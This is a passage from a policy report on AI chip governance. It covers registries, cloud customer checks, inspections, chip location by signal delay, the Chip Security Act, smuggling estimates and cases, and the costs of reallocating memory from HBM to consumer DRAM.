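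In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis examined how a US chip registry run by BIS would work. The first entries would be easy to collect, because Nvidia and AMD then had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. A cap would also have to cover the chips that Google and Amazon design and mostly rent out, but that only adds a few companies. Later entries would be harder to collect. If a Malaysian company sold 100 chips to a Thai one, the US government would depend on those two companies to report the sale. It could threaten to deny American technology to companies that did not report, but the group expected allies to object to the surveillance.

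A registry also depends on accurate reports. If the Malaysian company sold the chips to a smuggler without reporting the sale, the registry would still list them in Malaysia. A forged serial number could disguise one chip as another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of enforcement tools, describes a possible remedy that identifies each chip by tiny physical differences left over from manufacturing, but researchers have not yet established how secure this would be. Officials can already search customs records for suspicious trade routes, but those records do not identify individual chips.

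### Customer checks by cloud companies

When a company rents out chips, officials need to know who is using them as well as who owns them. Cloud companies could check customers much as banks do, by asking who they are, who their owners are and what they plan to do. They could also add up each customer's chip-hours, without reading any code or data, and send a warning when the total approached a legal limit.

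The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) makes some of these checks compulsory. It requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any indirect ownership from China or another embargoed country. The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule's limits on later changes of use bind even a company that had no part in the original sale.

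A customer can still split its work among several data centres. Four unconnected data centres could each rent the equivalent of 600 H100s to the same Chinese company. Each would be below the limit of about 760, but the company would have 2,400 in total. To detect this, competing cloud companies would have to share customer records with one another or with the government.

Developers can divide a single training run in the same way. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could have been split into 58 parts of 10²² operations each, small enough to escape oversight under the MIRI treaty. Splitting a run slows it down because the sites must exchange data over long distances. But start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across several continents, using ordinary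 internet connections.

Cloud companies can also estimate what a customer is doing from its use of power, memory and the network. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but most of its alarms could still be false if training runs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software is wrong about 5% of each type, it would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so more than four in five alarms would be false. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

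### Inspecting a data centre

An inspector with a registry can check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. At a site that should hold 10,000, the inspector could ask to see 100 chips, chosen at random by serial number. If 200 were missing, the sample would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 were missing, the chance would fall to about 18%. Small samples are therefore good for catching large-scale diversion, but they might miss a smuggler who removed a few chips at a time.

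The operator must not know in advance which chips will be sampled, and preferably should not know the date either. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises a bill before Congress for mentioning only "periodic" audits, since an operator with enough warning could move incriminating equipment. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors also use short-notice visits. The bill's wording would still allow the Commerce Department to require surprise inspections.

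A site visit cannot show what the chips computed the week before. Electricity records show roughly how hard a site was working, but not whether it was training AI or running a climate simulation. They are also of little use for finding small undeclared clusters. Training the language model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, which would be easy to miss among ordinary business users.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

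Officials can check a chip's location between visits by timing its replies to a server, called a landmark, at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back. The signature confirms which chip replied. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time the exchange took limits how far the chip can be from the landmark.

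Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, where the landmark is. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond through empty space and about 200 km through optical fibre. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 5 × 300 = 1,500 km, so the chip must be within 750 km of the landmark. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A round trip to Shenzhen would take 2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds through a perfectly straight fibre, and more than 17 even through empty space.

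The test can confirm that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply does not prove that the chip is somewhere forbidden. If the exchange takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore behind a congested network. Officials would have to treat repeated slow replies, or silence, as a reason to investigate.

The result is also less precise if the chip takes time to sign the number, because each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the possible distance. This matters where an allowed country lies close to a forbidden one. More landmarks would help, and Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could sign the replies, so this method does not require a new chip.

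A smuggler cannot cheat by forwarding the messages through a computer in Singapore, because the messages still have to travel to the chip and back. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could copy it to a machine in Singapore, which would then answer in the chip's place. The test also fails if the chip is never online. Officials would need to repeat the test often, because a chip could be moved the day after it passes.

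### Counting operations inside the chip

Training limits require a record of what chips have done. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and data traffic, and Nvidia could adapt them to send signed totals to a regulator. However, engineers designed these counters to find faults, and operators can access them through the chip's built-in software. They would be adequate for a company that wanted to cooperate but not for one determined to cheat.

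One of the two stronger designs Ansari describes spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance that falls as the chip works, and shuts down part of the chip if the allowance runs out before a regulator renews it. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for protection against attackers who find secret keys by measuring a chip's power use.

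The other design seals a separate processor in a case with the AI chip, where it monitors all instructions and data going in or out. The processor would erase its secrets if anyone opened the case. A single case is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but nobody has published an estimate of how much the monitoring would slow the chip.

Neither design has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began now, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

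Even an accurate count of operations would not show what they were for. Inference, safety research and the training of a new model all use the same arithmetic, so verifying the compute shares that the AI Futures Project proposes would still require auditors inside the company.

A developer could support its account of a training run by saving copies of the model at intervals. An inspector could then rerun a few sections and check that the results matched. This would show that the declared run took place, but it wouldn't rule out a secret one. If the chips also kept a reliable count of their operations, the inspector could compare that count with the total for all the declared work. A large gap would suggest that the developer was hiding some of its work.

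Companies would prefer to prove how they use their chips without showing inspectors their models. Some AI chips can run code in a protected area that even their owner cannot read, then produce a signed statement about that code. Ansari's sources found that this protection did not yet work across several GPUs. Nvidia has since announced it for whole Vera Rubin racks, but a leading model's training run uses many racks.

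### How ready the tools are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring companies, verifying their claims or enforcing limits. Some get more than one rating because a simple version exists but a more secure one does not.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | working systems or prototypes exist | cloud billing records, site inspections, export controls, suspending cloud accounts |
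| Near-term | needs engineering but no basic research | customer checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | plausible, but without a working prototype | secure operation counters, proof of training, off-switches in chips |
| Speculative | an idea with no clear way to build it | chips that start a training run only after several governments sign |

Nine of the 20 methods have at least one version that governments or companies could use now. These versions rely on business records, visible buildings and existing legal powers, and none needs a new chip. They suit a government that regulates companies on its own territory. A treaty between rivals would depend much more on secure counters and proofs of training, which are years away, though inspections could begin immediately.

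These delays matter because governments can require new features in AI chips only while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all of them. Ansari estimates that this leverage will last until sometime between 2032 and 2036, so secure counters might become common just as the leverage disappears. Those dates are rough, but they are a good reason not to write a law that assumes the counters already exist.

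The ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, not from tests, and they leave out most of the costs to manufacturers. They also became outdated quickly. Ansari rated customer checks as near-term in April 2026, and by November BIS required a form of them. Ansari also rated location software as near-term, although Nvidia had already launched some.

### Nvidia's tracking software

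Nvidia introduced its location software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service for data centres. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that the company made it generally available for free in May 2026. The software also monitors the chips' health and checks the system for tampering. It estimates location from server data and signal delay, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 5% of the number that Amazon alone has agreed to deploy by mid-2028.

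On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that a new compliance chief will report to both chief executive Jensen Huang and the board. Nvidia will also check some sites in person, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

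The requirement covers the companies that Nvidia can most easily supervise. A smuggler who buys servers through a front company will not install the software, and a neocloud that diverts some of its chips could disconnect them first. The missing chips would at least give Nvidia a reason to ask questions. But Nvidia earns money from the customers it is checking, so officials would need access to the raw data to know whether it had followed up.

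### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such tracking by law. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone had diverted the chip, using techniques feasible when the Act became law. This probably means software and inspections, since secure counters will not be ready by then.

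Commerce could choose among inspections, written statements from companies and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These methods differ greatly in strength. A written statement is little use if the company itself is the smuggler, so the Act could be strict or nearly ineffective depending on how officials apply it. The requirement also seems not to cover chips that are already abroad and never change hands.

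The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the tracking requirement in March as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not comment, and Foster had nothing in writing. But Nvidia's own software already uses signal delay, so it is hard to sustain the claim that tracking is infeasible. Nobody has published a convincing test of whether tracking can withstand a determined smuggler.

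The Act is close to becoming law. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last person whose approval it needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. The same package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill at a similar stage in 2025, so none of this is certain until both chambers vote.

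### Who would do the checking

BIS would have to enforce most of these rules, and it is a small agency. Congress gave it about $191 million in 2024, when it had 500 to 600 staff, and about $235 million for fiscal 2026. Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips to China in a single quarter were about ten times that 2026 budget. For several years BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Convergence Analysis called the agency "severely underfunded" and doubted that it could run a registry without more money, which only Congress can provide.

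The cost of inspections would still be modest. If two inspectors spent a week at each of 500 foreign data centres four times a year, the work would take 4,000 inspector-weeks, or about 90 full-time staff. At $250,000 each, including travel, they would cost around $22 million a year, a little under a tenth of the agency's budget. (The number of sites and the salaries are guesses, but the answer would have to be wrong several times over before the programme became unaffordable.)

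Access is the bigger difficulty. American inspectors cannot enter a building in Malaysia without permission from its owner, and usually from the Malaysian government. BIS can refuse future licences to companies that keep inspectors out. In the November rule, it also threatened to impose import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower status under US export controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats require few staff but could damage relations with countries whose help the inspectors need.

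Memory audits would depend mostly on South Korean officials, who would have to inspect the largest DRAM factories themselves or let foreign auditors in.

### Privacy, security and trust

Privacy is a weak objection to location checks but a strong one to usage reports. A large data centre's address is rarely secret, and a location check needs to show only that a chip is within a certain distance of a landmark. A record of computation could reveal how large a model a company is training and when it will finish, which competitors and spies would value highly. Regulators could ask for less, such as a signed statement that a training run stayed below the limit, but they would then have to place more trust in the system that produced the statement.

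Security specialists worry that attackers could exploit any new connection to the chips. An intruder could use software installed on thousands of AI servers to see where the servers are and how busy they are, and one flaw could affect all of them. A location check needs only a short signed reply, with no power to control the chip. Nvidia says its service has no "kill switch", according to Mujtaba's report at the launch, *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*.

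Some proposals would allow chips to be disabled remotely. In one that Ansari describes, a chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. This would be very effective against smuggling, but whoever controlled the licences could disable another country's AI systems during a dispute, and so could anyone who stole the signing keys. Supporters suggest requiring several governments to agree before a chip could be disabled. Nobody has worked out the details, including what would happen if one government did not respond.

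No protection can keep out a well-equipped state that has the chip in its own laboratory, but Ansari argues that protection does not have to be unbreakable. To deter companies and criminals, it only needs to make cheating cost more than obeying. A state could open and alter a few chips but would struggle to do this to thousands, and inspectors could look for traces of tampering. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would be more dangerous because it would affect every chip.

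Foreign customers may also avoid hardware that reports to an American company or government. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia about tracking features and possible backdoors, and the Semiconductor Industry Association fears that exports would fall. But three companies that develop location technology, and would profit from the requirement, told congressional leaders in a letter that they expect reliable checks to speed up export approvals and increase sales, according to an NBC report that 鲍 summarised.

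Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds will provide only limited evidence of whether customers will accept tracking, because AI chips are scarce. A cloud company in Singapore can hardly refuse Nvidia's conditions when another buyer would take its place. Customers will be freer to object once supply catches up, and by then Huawei or another rival may be able to sell them chips without tracking.

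## Evasion of chip rules and its scale

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and some Chinese buyers have paid smugglers far more than the manufacturer's price. No other allocation rule for AI hardware has faced such determined buyers for so long, so these restrictions provide the best evidence of how much hardware buyers can still get under such a rule. Companies have also got around the restrictions in generally legal ways, by renting chips abroad, buying them before a deadline, and ordering chips designed to fall just below the limit.

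### Estimating an illegal trade

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total from known cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It modelled both shell companies that buy fairly small numbers from resellers and working cloud companies that buy large numbers directly and pass some on. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

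Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher total, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It covers two years instead of one and assumes that many of the chips were newer, more powerful models.

Epoch AI made the calculation in two ways. The first starts from public allegations, which cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detected, which nobody has measured for chips. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, partly because researchers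 have found similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The second calculation multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It gives a median of 700,000 chips, against 530,000 for the first. The similar medians are only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because both ranges are very wide and the second method takes many of its inputs from CNAS. The newsletter ChinaTalk also started from CNAS's figures, so the three estimates below are far from independent.

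| Estimate | Period | Chips, median and 90% range | H100-equivalents, median and 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the allegations in Epoch AI's list. One concerns servers from the American company Super Micro Computer, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges in the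 Megaspeed case. If the missing chips turn out to have an innocent explanation, the estimate of total smuggling should fall considerably.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, but trade statistics also differ for legitimate reasons. For example, Malaysia might record a shipment that passes through Hong Kong as an export to Hong Kong.

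C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, documented far less. It found 50 suspicious shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years, and 56 restricted chips in six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. It counted only chips explicitly named in the records and considers its totals almost certainly too low. The estimates of several hundred thousand chips rely heavily on inference, but the trade data and criminal cases make an illicit trade worth billions of dollars very likely.

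### A year of doubt about subsidiaries

Besides smuggling, Chinese companies could also seek restricted chips through their foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere outside the United States. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licensing system. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new system, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, for example, could then try to buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

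*The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which a person in the chip supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through the loophole. The estimate comes from one anonymous source, and the chips did not necessarily enter China. It is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement that Commerce had already told it by letter that it needed licences for such sales. If Nvidia obeyed the letter, its chips must have reached the subsidiaries mainly through server makers and resellers.

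BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) confirmed that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed. But BIS let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they had already installed "until further notice". The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* describes the guidance as affecting only future sales. Buyers who had used the gap therefore kept most of what they gained. The guidance is only a few paragraphs long, and BIS could have published it in May 2025.

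Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticised the H200 approvals, pointed out that the guidance left another gap because foundries such as TSMC no longer had to check as carefully whether a customer was a front for a Chinese chip designer. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed this gap by giving foundries fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

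The guidance also covers only destinations outside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had obtained advanced chips, and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. An export licence requirement cannot stop a sale between two American addresses, because that sale is not an export.

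### What the criminal cases show

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI hardware to China. Epoch AI converts this to roughly 80,000 chips. Prosecutors allege that most of the hardware went to China, but the indictment gives a specific figure only for the $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in April and May 2025.

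Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged the company. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that an inquiry led by the company's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme.

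The case also exposes a weakness in inspections. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an August 2025 check in which Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies, that the real servers were already in China, and that Sun and others switched serial numbers before a government inspection. Sampling chips by serial number would not have caught this unless inspectors had also tested whether the machines ran.

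Other cases are much smaller. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100-class chips believed to have reached China. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China, which would be 592 chips at eight per server. In October, US authorities arrested a California company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). The five US prosecutions that EconoTimes examined have produced guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence.

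Prosecution is slow compared with the working life of a chip. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, the charges came about 29 months later, and Liaw is not due in court until May 2027. Although a conviction may deter other smugglers, a chip diverted at the start will by then be several generations old and will have done much of its useful work.

Smuggling profits are also large relative to the enforcement budget. CNAS calculated that three reported cases probably earned smugglers about $140 million, while BIS has $55 million a year for enforcement. Enforcement may have problems besides a lack of money. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports that insiders accuse Commerce's leaders of obstructing investigations. Commerce says it handled the Megaspeed inquiry "strictly by the book".

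### Staying within the law

Redesigning chips has been one of the largest legal ways around the rules. After the first controls in 2022, Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Gregory Allen testified to a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when the United States restricted the H800 too. By early 2024, industry sources were telling him that smugglers were moving H100s on a large scale. Buyers seem to have preferred the slightly worse H800 to a smuggled H100 while the H800 was legal.

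The same thing happened with the H20, the next chip that Nvidia designed for China. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States began requiring a licence in April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a third of its median estimate for smuggling. They cost about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, while an H100 cost around $31,000 in 2025. This comparison overstates the extra cost because the H20's fast memory makes it more useful for inference. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July. When the United States lifted the restriction in July, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall, though Beijing soon limited H20 imports itself.

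Closing one route to chips can push buyers to another. A government that wants less smuggling may do better to allow sales of a weaker chip, if it can tolerate how buyers use it.

Renting compute avoids the need to move hardware. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and bring the models home. The total amount of rented compute is unknown. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS gave no figure when it restricted rentals in November 2026. A May 2026 essay, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were available to rent worldwide. Renting 7% of that would give Chinese companies about as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled.

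Governments can stop cloud rental of chips more easily than smuggling. A cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes, but US officials have no practical way to switch off a chip that has been smuggled into China.

Advance notice of a rule gives buyers time to stock up. In March 2025, two months before the compliance deadline for the AI Diffusion rule, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia, up 366% on a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of the increase probably came from ordinary growth in Malaysian data centres, and some of the computers may have been on their way to China. BIS dropped the rule before the deadline.

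BIS gave less warning in November 2026, when its remote-access rule took effect three days after it released the text. Even so, Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) describes companies trying to reserve overseas capacity the week before. The report relies on three unnamed people, but such behaviour would make sense, particularly because existing operators had a grace period.

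Switching to domestic chips takes longest. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips for training. Epoch AI attributes the reluctance to buggy, poorly documented software, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years when they can get them. They can still train on domestic chips at a higher cost. Once a company has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips, it has less reason to return to Nvidia, so it could keep using domestic chips even after the rule is lifted.

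### What a memory ration would face

Officials enforcing a domestic ration of ordinary DRAM could inspect companies on their own territory, which is one advantage over chip controls. In other respects the ration would probably be easier to evade, because memory chips are much harder to track than AI chips.

Evasion would begin with the applications, because firms could get more by overstating their needs. Suppose three device makers each need 50 units of memory and officials have 100 to share in proportion to claims. If all three are honest, each gets about 33. If one claims 100, it gets the 50 it needs, while the others get 25 each. Next time all three claim 100 and each gets about 33 again, but total claims are now three times the supply and officials no longer know how bad the shortage is. Chipmakers suspected customers of the same kind of exaggeration during the 2021 shortage.

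Officials could base shares on past purchases instead. This would make lying harder, but it would reward companies that had already stockpiled and leave nothing for a new manufacturer. If officials announced the formula in advance, companies would buy more to raise their future share. Large buyers would also rush to sign contracts before the ration began.

Buyers would be tempted to resell chips even if every application were truthful. At the $48 contract price and the 30–50% spot premium that Team Group reported, a laptop maker could earn $14–24 by reselling each chip, or $115–192 on the memory for one 16 GB machine. That is probably more than it earns from building and selling a cheap laptop. If the government also held down the price of reserved memory, reselling it would be even more profitable.

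Technical limits on how chips are used can also fail, as Nvidia's attempt to separate gamers from cryptocurrency miners shows. In early 2021, miners were buying large numbers of graphics cards meant for video games. Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed, and it introduced separate cards for miners. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit. It put stronger limits on more cards that May, but mining programs had recovered about 70% of the full speed by August and all of it by May 2022. Miners also had good reason to avoid the special cards, which they couldn't resell to gamers because the cards had no display outputs.

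Nvidia had at least some control over what its cards did. A DRAM chip only stores what a processor sends it, so a manufacturer has no comparable way to make it work in a laptop but not in a server. Server modules differ from laptop modules, but a company with the right equipment could put the same DDR5 chips on either.

Companies could also redesign products to meet the definition, as Nvidia did with the H20. If a government reserved DRAM for personal computers, a manufacturer could sell a machine with 512 GB of memory as a "workstation", and a business could run AI models on a room full of them. Officials could cap the memory in each device, but they would then need exceptions for film editors and engineers. If a country instead limited data centres' use of memory, cloud companies could build in the next country, and most of their customers would hardly notice because they already use the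 machines over the internet.

### Raising the price of evasion

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled compute makes up about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's. This implies that China had roughly 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and would have had about 6% without smuggling. Both shares leave out rented chips, and China's share is low partly because of Beijing's own import limits. Still, Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought more chips if they could have ordered freely, so smuggling on this scale does not show that the chip controls have failed.

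Evasion is also expensive. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and the buyer presumably gets no warranty or official support. The premium may not always have been so high, since CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Legal routes also become more expensive when lenders worry that a government will close them. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the November rule had disrupted four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centres serving Chinese companies. None of the deals had collapsed, but a delay can leave a developer a generation of chips behind.

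How much leakage a government can accept depends on its aim. If officials reserved enough memory for 50 million laptops and dealers diverted a tenth of it, manufacturers could still make 45 million. A limit meant to keep a rival behind can also work with some leakage, as long as the rival pays more and waits longer. A ban on large training runs can fail with much less leakage. The 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites could reach the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about six hours if they were working together in one data centre at 40% of their top speed.

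## What reallocation would cost and who would pay

An allocation rule would have a cost even if everyone obeyed it, because it would take memory from buyers who are willing to pay for it. A small model gives a rough idea of how large that cost might be and who would bear it.

### Moving five wafers in a hundred

Suppose the world's memory makers can process 100 wafers and cannot add more for a year or two. That limit is realistic, since *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips* (Tews, 2026) puts the time from planning a DRAM factory to producing chips at three to five years. The makers use 25 wafers for HBM, 40 for consumer devices, and 35 for servers, cars and everything else. Those 35 stay fixed. The split is illustrative, but 25 falls between the share of nearly 20% that TrendForce relayed for AI in 2026 and the 30% that CSIS suggests a single Nvidia product could take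 by 2027.

A public rule now moves 5 wafers from HBM to consumer DRAM. Consumer supply rises by 12.5%, from 40 wafers to 45, and HBM supply falls by 20%, from 25 to 20.

The effect on prices depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. At an assumed elasticity of 1, buyers spend the same total whatever the price, so 12.5% more consumer memory lowers its price to 1 ÷ 1.125 = 0.89 of the old level, a drop of 11%. At an assumed elasticity of 0.5, buyers respond less to price, so sellers must cut it further to sell the extra memory, to (1 ÷ 1.125)² = 0.79 of the old level, a drop of 21%.

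The price of a laptop changes much less, because memory is only part of its cost. CSIS puts DRAM at up to 30% of the input costs of phones and laptops. A laptop that costs $1,000 to build would therefore contain up to $300 of memory, and the rule would save its maker up to $33 at an elasticity of 1, or up to $63 at 0.5. Shoppers would get that saving only if the maker passed it on.

Actual price rises suggest that 30% is about right. Tews reports that memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, while PC makers confirmed price increases of 15–20%. If the makers passed on the whole increase, memory was 17–22% of a PC's cost before the rise and 28–35% after it. This check is rough because makers also had older, cheaper memory in stock.

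Scaling the 100 wafers up to the world's actual output gives an estimate of how many AI chips the rule would prevent. OpenAI's reported ceiling of 900,000 wafers a month was around 40% of world output, which implies a total of about 2.25 million a month. Five per cent of that, over a year, is 1.35 million wafers. If a wafer yields 900 good DDR5 chips of 2 GB each, it holds 1,800 GB. At the 3-to-1 trade ratio, the same wafer would hold 600 GB of HBM, enough for just over two of Nvidia's B300s. The rule would prevent about 2.8 million B300s a year, more than the 2 million GPUs that Amazon has agreed to deploy by mid-2028. In return, it would supply memory for roughly 150 million laptops a year.

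If each AI chip had 384 GB of memory instead of 288, the loss would be 2.1 million chips. The loss would also be smaller if something other than HBM, such as packaging, limited production, or if designers put less memory in each chip.

### Who gains and who loses

We first assume that the last wafer is worth the same in either use. Moving the first wafer then costs almost nothing, but each further one widens the gap between what HBM buyers and consumer buyers would pay. The total loss is approximately half the quantity moved times the final gap. If both groups' demand has an elasticity of 1, moving 5 wafers makes HBM 25% more expensive and consumer memory 11% cheaper, so the final gap is 36% of a wafer's original price. The loss is ½ × 5 × 0.36, or about 0.9 of a wafer's value.

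DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $192.6 billion, so 1% of the world's wafers brings in about $7.7 billion a year. In money, the results are:

| Effect over a year | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of consumer memory | down 11% | down 21% |
| Price of HBM | up 25% | up 56% |
| Buyers of consumer memory | gain $36 billion | gain $69 billion |
| Buyers of HBM | lose $43 billion | lose $98 billion |
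| Memory makers | no change | gain $14 billion |
| Net loss | $7 billion | $15 billion |

Reallocation would transfer far more money between parties than it would destroy. The memory makers may gain, because they would sell less HBM but at a much higher price. This extra profit is a scarcity rent, and contracts affect who receives it. Where HBM prices are fixed for the year, Nvidia would pay the old price for its memory and could charge more for its chips. If Nvidia didn't raise its prices, the cloud companies that received the chips would keep the rent instead.

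Small AI developers would probably lose the most. The largest companies have multiyear contracts and can afford higher prices. CSIS expects smaller companies, universities and even governments to have less access to compute as memory becomes more expensive. A 20% cut in AI chips would therefore probably not reduce everyone's supply by 20%.

### Testing the assumptions

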